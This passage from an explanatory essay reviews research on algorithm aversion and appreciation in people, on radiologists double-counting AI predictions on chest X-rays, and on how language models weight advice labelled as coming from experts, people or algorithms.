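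Among participants who saw both the model's results and their own, the model's forecasts missed a student's percentile by 23 points on average, compared with 27 for the participants' forecasts. People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than people who hadn't. Across the five studies, 83% of participants who saw both sets of results saw the model do better, but the participants who saw both were still among the least likely to choose it.

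The same thing happened in a task where the model's advantage was much larger. Participants ranked US states by the number of departing airline passengers and were off by about eight places, while the model was off by about four. It also happened when people chose between the model and another participant, rather than between the model and themselves.

Some loss of confidence in the model was reasonable, because anyone who expects a model to be nearly perfect should think less of it after seeing it miss by 23 points. The same reasoning applies to human forecasts, but seeing the model's results lowered confidence in the model in all four studies that tested this, while seeing the human results clearly lowered confidence in the human in only one. Fifteen forecasts are a short record, so a few participants had good reason to think they were better than the model. That can't explain most of the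 effect, because even people who had just seen the model win were less likely to choose it, although in one of the four studies this difference could have been due to chance.

A later paper by the same researchers, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly.

Aversion also depends on the task. *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (Castelo, Lehmann and Bos, 2019) found that people rely on algorithms less for tasks that seem subjective. *Let the Machine Decide* (2019), their summary of this work, describes an online advertising experiment. For dating advice, 2.1% of people clicked when the advertisement offered a human adviser and 0.5% when it offered an algorithm. For financial advice, the rates were 1.8% and 1.6%.

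The way researchers describe a task can change how much people rely on an algorithm. In another of these experiments, people used an algorithm to help predict a stock index. On a scale from 0 to 1, their reliance on it was 0.41 after they read that share prices depend on numerical indicators, and 0.22 after they read that feelings and intuition drive prices. The gap disappeared when they also read that algorithms can create art and recognise emotions.

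### Algorithm appreciation

Logg and colleagues found the opposite tendency, which they call algorithm appreciation. They asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, then gave everyone the same advice of 163 pounds (he weighed 164). Some participants read that the figure was the average guess of people in an earlier experiment, and others read that an algorithm had calculated it from such guesses. Both descriptions were true, since the algorithm was an average. Participants gave the advice a weight of 0.30 when told it came from people and 0.45 when told it came from an algorithm.

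People also gave algorithmic advice more weight than human advice in less mathematical tasks. When they predicted songs' positions in the charts, the weights were 0.37 for algorithmic advice and 0.21 for human advice. When they predicted how attractive one stranger would find another, the weights were 0.38 and 0.26. The researchers also asked 119 academics, many of whom study decision-making, to predict the results of the attraction experiment. On average, the academics expected people to give human advice 0.14 more weight than algorithmic advice, but people gave it about 0.1 less.

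Even people who prefer algorithms can use them too little. In another experiment, the human advice came from one randomly chosen person and the algorithm's was based on the estimates of 314 people. If everyone is equally accurate, the best weights are 0.5 for the single person's advice and almost 1 for the algorithm's. Participants gave the person's advice a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's 0.34, so they favoured the algorithm but fell much further short of the best weight for it.

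Logg and colleagues compared 301 ordinary participants with 70 US national security professionals who had experience in forecasting. The professionals gave little weight to advice, whether it came from people or from an algorithm. When the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than those of the ordinary participants.

### Why people avoid algorithms in some studies and prefer them in others

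Logg's and Dietvorst's findings conflict much less than the titles of their papers suggest. Logg's participants never saw their adviser make a mistake, whereas aversion in Dietvorst's studies appeared after people had seen the model's errors. Before seeing any results, Dietvorst's participants either preferred the model or were about evenly split.

The studies also differed in what people could choose instead of the algorithm. Using Dietvorst's airline task, Logg and colleagues asked participants to choose whose estimate would determine their bonus. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the algorithm, compared with 66% when the alternative was their own. Some apparent aversion to algorithms is therefore a preference for one's own judgement, which would also make people less likely to follow human advisers.

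Beliefs about who is good at a task explain more of the pattern. In *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022) gave people identical advice labelled with an icon of a person or a computer. The four tasks were dating paintings, recognising cities, guessing incomes from census data, and spotting sarcasm. About two-thirds of participants thought AI would do better at the first three, and on those tasks people changed their answers more often when the advice seemed to come from AI. For sarcasm, 80% thought people would do better, and the human label had the stronger effect. Once people had decided to use the advice, the label made little difference to how much they changed their answers.

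A Bayesian who knows nothing else about two sources may reasonably use their labels as evidence, trusting a calculator more for arithmetic and a person more for sarcasm. But Vodrahalli and colleagues had told everyone that the advice was 80% accurate, whichever label it had, which should have made the label largely irrelevant. The label still affected whether people used the advice.

Seeing an algorithm's results can also increase trust if the results are good. Zhang (2023), in *Taking Advice from ChatGPT*, had 118 students answer multiple-choice questions with advice from GPT-3.5, and showed them the correct answer each time. Labelling the source an "AI chatbot" or an "expert" made no clear difference to how much weight students gave the advice, but they gave it more weight when its earlier answers had been more accurate. The weight rose by about 0.06 for every ten-percentage-point increase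 in the accuracy they should have expected from the chatbot, given its answers so far. The students still gave the advice less than half the weight that would have been best for their scores.

These experiments suggest that people start with a rough idea of how good algorithms are at a task and adjust it as they see results. Starting this way is close to what a Bayesian would do without a record of the algorithm's past performance. The adjustment is less sound, because people seem to penalise an algorithm for errors that they would forgive in a person.

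### Counting the same X-ray twice

Automation bias is the mistake of giving an algorithm's prediction too much weight relative to one's own information, and automation neglect is the mistake of giving it too little. Neither term covers misjudging how much one's own information overlaps with the algorithm's.

The economists Enke and Zimmermann studied the general form of that problem, which they call correlation neglect. Suppose four gauges read 100, 40, 40 and 40 cm. You see the first reading. Three other people each average it with the reading from a different one of the other gauges, and each tells you 70. Your four numbers average 77.5, but the four gauge readings average only 55. You could recover each reading of 40 by doubling the 70 and subtracting 100. In Enke and Zimmermann's experiments, published in 2019, many people instead treated reports that shared a signal as though they were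 independent.

A large experiment with doctors suggests that professionals make a similar mistake with AI. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 radiologists to assess chest X-rays. Each worked under four conditions: with the X-ray alone, with AI predictions added, with the patient's clinical history added, and with both added. The AI estimated the probability of each possible disease using only the X-ray, so only the radiologists had access to the clinical history. The researchers measured accuracy by agreement with a panel of five experienced chest specialists, because most of these diseases have no definitive test.

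By this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Yet showing them its predictions didn't improve their assessments on average, while showing them the clinical history did. The radiologists did move their probabilities towards the AI's predictions. This improved their assessments when the AI was confident and made them worse when it was uncertain. Seeing the predictions also helped radiologists who were uncertain and harmed the assessments of those who were confident.

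By Good's theorem, extra information can't be expected to harm a Bayesian with correct beliefs about its source. Agarwal and colleagues therefore tested several models of how the radiologists updated. In the best-fitting model, the radiologists gave the AI too little weight and mistakenly treated its prediction as independent of what they had already seen.

An example shows why the second mistake is worse. Suppose a disease has a base rate of 20%, which is odds of 0.25. A radiologist sees a shadow on the X-ray that quadruples the odds to 1, or a probability of 50%. The AI also gives 50%, based on the same shadow.

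- The right answer is still 50%, because the AI has found nothing new.
- A radiologist who treats the prediction as independent multiplies the odds by four again and reaches 80%.
- One who also gives the AI only half its weight, measured in log-odds, multiplies by √4 = 2 and reaches 67%.

If treatment makes sense only above 60%, the AI's prediction has led both radiologists to treat a patient they should not have treated.

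Giving the AI too little weight can't do this on its own. Suppose instead that the AI has found something new that quadruples the odds, raising the correct probability from 50% to 80%. A radiologist who gives it half its weight moves to 67%, which is too low but better than 50%. Agarwal and colleagues prove this result more generally. In the shared-shadow example, the underweighting even limited the damage, because persuading that radiologist to trust the AI more without explaining the overlap would have made the diagnosis worse.

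Agarwal and colleagues then worked out who should assess each case, accounting for the cost of radiologists' time. For most patients, the best choice was either the AI alone or a radiologist who hadn't seen its prediction. Having radiologists work with the AI was rarely best, although it would have been best much more often if they had combined the information correctly. Pranav Rajpurkar, who co-wrote the study, had already argued for a clear separation of roles in a 2025 editorial with the cardiologist Eric Topol, published by the Radiological Society of North America.

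The experiment used a system trained on about 250,000 X-rays and described in 2019. A newer system that also read the clinical history would leave radiologists with less information that the system lacks. Its predictions would also overlap more with what radiologists already know, so treating them as independent of the radiologists' own judgments would cause larger errors.

### When people and AI do worse together

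The radiologists' result is not unusual. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 370 measurements from 106 experiments dated January 2020 to June 2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two did alone.

This comparison is demanding. If a person is right 70% of the time, an AI 90% and the two together 85%, the combination counts as a failure, even though it is 15 percentage points more accurate than the person alone. Someone setting up such a system also may not know beforehand whether the person or the AI is better. But if the AI is known to be better and the person has no extra information, adding the person is likely to reduce accuracy.

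The average also covers very different cases. According to MIT Sloan's account of the research, combining people and AI was more promising when people were better than the AI at the task, and when the task was to create something rather than make a decision. A person who is better than the AI overall may also be better at noticing when it is wrong. The experiments all date from before July 2023, so most of them tested AI systems far weaker than current ones.

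People and AI can do better together if neither sees the other's answer first. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses for over 2,100 realistic case descriptions. Groups that pooled human and AI diagnoses were more accurate than groups of only people or only AI systems, because people and AI tended to make different mistakes. In the radiologist experiment, by contrast, each doctor had to combine the AI's prediction with a private impression in their head, and the double counting occurred at that step.

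### Language models betting on people and algorithms

If language models learn attitudes from human text, they might also distrust algorithms. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (Bo, Mok and Anderson, 2026) tests this with experiments adapted from Castelo and Dietvorst. The researchers tested eight models in mid-2024 and six newer ones in January 2026.

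The researchers first asked each model to rate, from 1 to 100, how much it would trust a human expert and an algorithm with each of 27 tasks, such as diagnosing a disease or recommending music. All eight of the 2024 models rated human experts higher on average, by 5 to 31 points. The models also tended to favour human experts most on the tasks where Castelo's human participants had done so.

In the second test, each model saw ten past predictions by a human expert and ten by an algorithm, with the outcomes, and had to bet $100 on one of the two predictors. One predictor was 90% accurate and the other 50%. The human was the better predictor in half the trials, so a model that bet on the more accurate one would have chosen the human and the algorithm about equally often. The 2024 models bet on the algorithm about 70% of the time when the task was to predict students' performance or whether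 offenders would reoffend. They showed no such preference when both predictors were algorithms called A and B.

The table gives the chance that a model bet on the better predictor in a typical task, calculated from the researchers' regressions.

| Better predictor | Smaller models, 2024 | Larger models, 2024 | Smaller models, 2026 | Larger models, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 31% | 68% | 93% | 96% |
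| Algorithm | 78% | 97% | 98% | over 99% |

The smaller models of 2024 were more likely to bet on the algorithm even when the human had done much better. Ten cases are enough to make that a clear mistake. Suppose the human got nine right and the algorithm got five. A Bayesian with no initial view of either's accuracy would be 97% confident that the human was more accurate. To bet on the algorithm, a model would need to start with odds of about 30 to 1 that the algorithm was more accurate, just because it was an algorithm.

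Most of this problem had gone by January 2026, when newer models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 4 Maverick, usually bet on the better predictor. They may still have leaned slightly towards algorithms, but the evidence was borderline (p = 0.06). Their stated trust had changed too. On average, five of the six models rated humans and algorithms about equally, while GPT-5 rated algorithms slightly higher. All six rated the algorithm above the human more often than the reverse. The contrast in the paper's abstract between models' stated trust in people and their bets on algorithms therefore describes the models of 2024.

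Bo and colleagues can't tell whether better reasoning, different training data or both caused the change. Whatever the cause, their two sets of results show that a finding about "language models" can quickly go out of date.

The models' stated ratings also depended on how the algorithm was described. The human was always a relevant expert, such as a cardiologist, while the alternative was just "an algorithm". The 2024 models' preference for people shrank when the researchers called the alternative an expert algorithm and grew when they called it an LLM agent. Much of the apparent preference for humans may therefore have been a preference for experts.

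### Wrong answers from "experts"

Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, tested how a source's label affects a receiver that has no record of the source's past accuracy. They gave four models 300 yes-or-no questions from each of three datasets. Before answering, a model read that one, three, five or nine friends, experts or other language models had all given a certain answer. They made that answer right half the time, so the messages contained no useful information.

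The table shows how often the models gave the wrong answer when nine sources had all given it. The last column shows how often they were wrong with no message.

| Questions | Nine experts | Nine other models | No message (range across models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 36.5% | 16.0% | 10–12% |
| Reasoning | 39.0% | 15.5% | 4–11% |
| Moral judgement | 63.9% | 38.7% | 13–38% |

On the first two sets of questions, nine other models that agreed on a wrong answer had only a modest effect, since the receivers would have made many of those mistakes anyway. Nine experts had a much larger effect. Friends influenced the receivers about as much as other models did, which again suggests that the claim of expertise mattered more than the claim of being human.

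For Llama 3.3 70B, the researchers could measure how far each message moved the odds. When nine experts gave the same wrong answer to a reading question, the log-odds of that answer rose by 7.97 on average, equivalent to a likelihood ratio of about 2,900. The rise was 3.70 for nine other models, a ratio of about 40, and 2.31 for nine friends, a ratio of about 10. A Bayesian would update by the same amounts if the nine sources were independent and each expert was right 71% of the time, each model 60% and each friend 56%.

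Those accuracies don't seem excessive for real, independent sources. Following a unanimous panel of real experts would often be sensible, so the test can't show that the model gave experts too much weight in general. However, the message gave the model no reason to think that the nine had formed their opinions separately.

In a second experiment, the models saw one human and one other language model give opposite answers. They changed their own answer in only 4% to 13% of cases. When they did, they switched to the human's answer 81% to 95% of the time if the human was an expert. If the human was a friend, they did so only 28% to 40% of the time and more often switched to the other model's answer.

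These labels are easy to make up. A web page or another agent can attribute an answer to nine experts when no one was consulted. An agent should therefore try to confirm who a source is before letting the description affect its beliefs.

When the receiver has evidence of accuracy, source labels may matter much less. In each round of an experiment, Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025), in *Human aversion?*, showed GPT-4 how accurate two sources had been in the previous round, then had it combine their numerical forecasts. When both sources were fairly inaccurate, a "human" label lowered a forecast's weight by about 1.5 points out of 100 compared with no label, while a "machine learning" label made no clear difference.

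The researchers also conclude that GPT-4 penalised human errors more severely than machine errors, but their estimates don't support this. Each extra unit of error reduced the weight GPT-4 gave a source by 0.29 points if the source was labelled human and 0.30 points if it was labelled a machine. In the same study, GPT-4 reported about the same trust in human and unlabelled sources but gave the human ones less weight, so asking a model how much it trusts a source doesn't reliably show how much it will use that source.

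Bo's older models seemed to favour algorithms while Bajaj and Tiganj's seemed to favour people, but the two experiments used different tasks. Bo's showed the models a record of predictions to compare, while Bajaj and Tiganj's gave them only an answer and a description of who had given it. No study has yet varied the description of the source, its record and the type of task together on current models, so it is too early to conclude that language models in general favour either people or algorithms.

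### What carries over from people to models

The best weight to give advice depends on how accurate the advice and the receiver's own estimate are and how their errors are related, whether they come from people or models. The weight of advice alone therefore can't show whether a receiver trusts a source too much. A weight of 0.9 could be right for an agent that consults a good weather model and far too high for one that consults a weaker copy of itself.

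Recording an answer before the advice arrives is useful when testing both people and language models, and it is easier with models. Agarwal and colleagues waited at least two weeks before showing a radiologist the same patient again, hoping the doctor would have forgotten the case. A researcher can run a language model on the same question with and without advice, and neither run can influence the other. Repeating both runs many times also separates the effect of the advice from the model's ordinary variation. An agent in use may behave differently, though, because its first answer often stays in its input and can affect what it does next.

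Both the radiologists and some language models failed to account for shared information. The radiologists treated the AI's reading of an X-ray as independent of their own, and the models became more confident after being given several copies of one news story. The causes may differ, but a program that removes copies or divides out shared evidence works in either case. The best recent models are harder to compare with the radiologists, because those models weighed dependent reports almost perfectly when a prompt stated the exact correlation, and nobody gave the radiologists such a figure.

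People tend to overrate their own judgement, which helps explain why they give advice too little weight. In Logg's airline task, participants were more confident in their own estimates than in another participant's before they had seen the question. This bias is less likely to carry over to language models. The open-weight models in Kawada and Kellis's trials made nearly the opposite mistake, giving too little weight to their prior beliefs. A method that makes people more willing to take advice could therefore make such a model less accurate.

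Effort affects people and models differently. A tired doctor may accept an AI's prediction to save time, and training or incentives may not change that on a busy day. A language model may also skip a check it could perform, but a developer can require the check every time and knows roughly how much extra computation it will need.

Unlike language models, people also have to answer for their decisions and have careers and licences to protect. A radiologist who overrules an AI and misses a tumour may face a lawsuit, and a forecaster may fear losing the job to a good algorithm. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that aversion may be stronger among people an algorithm could replace, because their participants were more willing to bet on the model against someone else than against themselves.

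A model can nevertheless reproduce an attitude that people hold for such reasons, because it learns from what they write. This may be why the models of 2024 rated human experts higher than algorithms on many of the tasks where people did. Remedies that address people's reasons, such as letting them adjust an algorithm's forecasts, may then have no effect on a model. The attitude can also disappear in a new version of a model, as it largely did between Bo's two tests, so developers need to repeat the tests on each new version.
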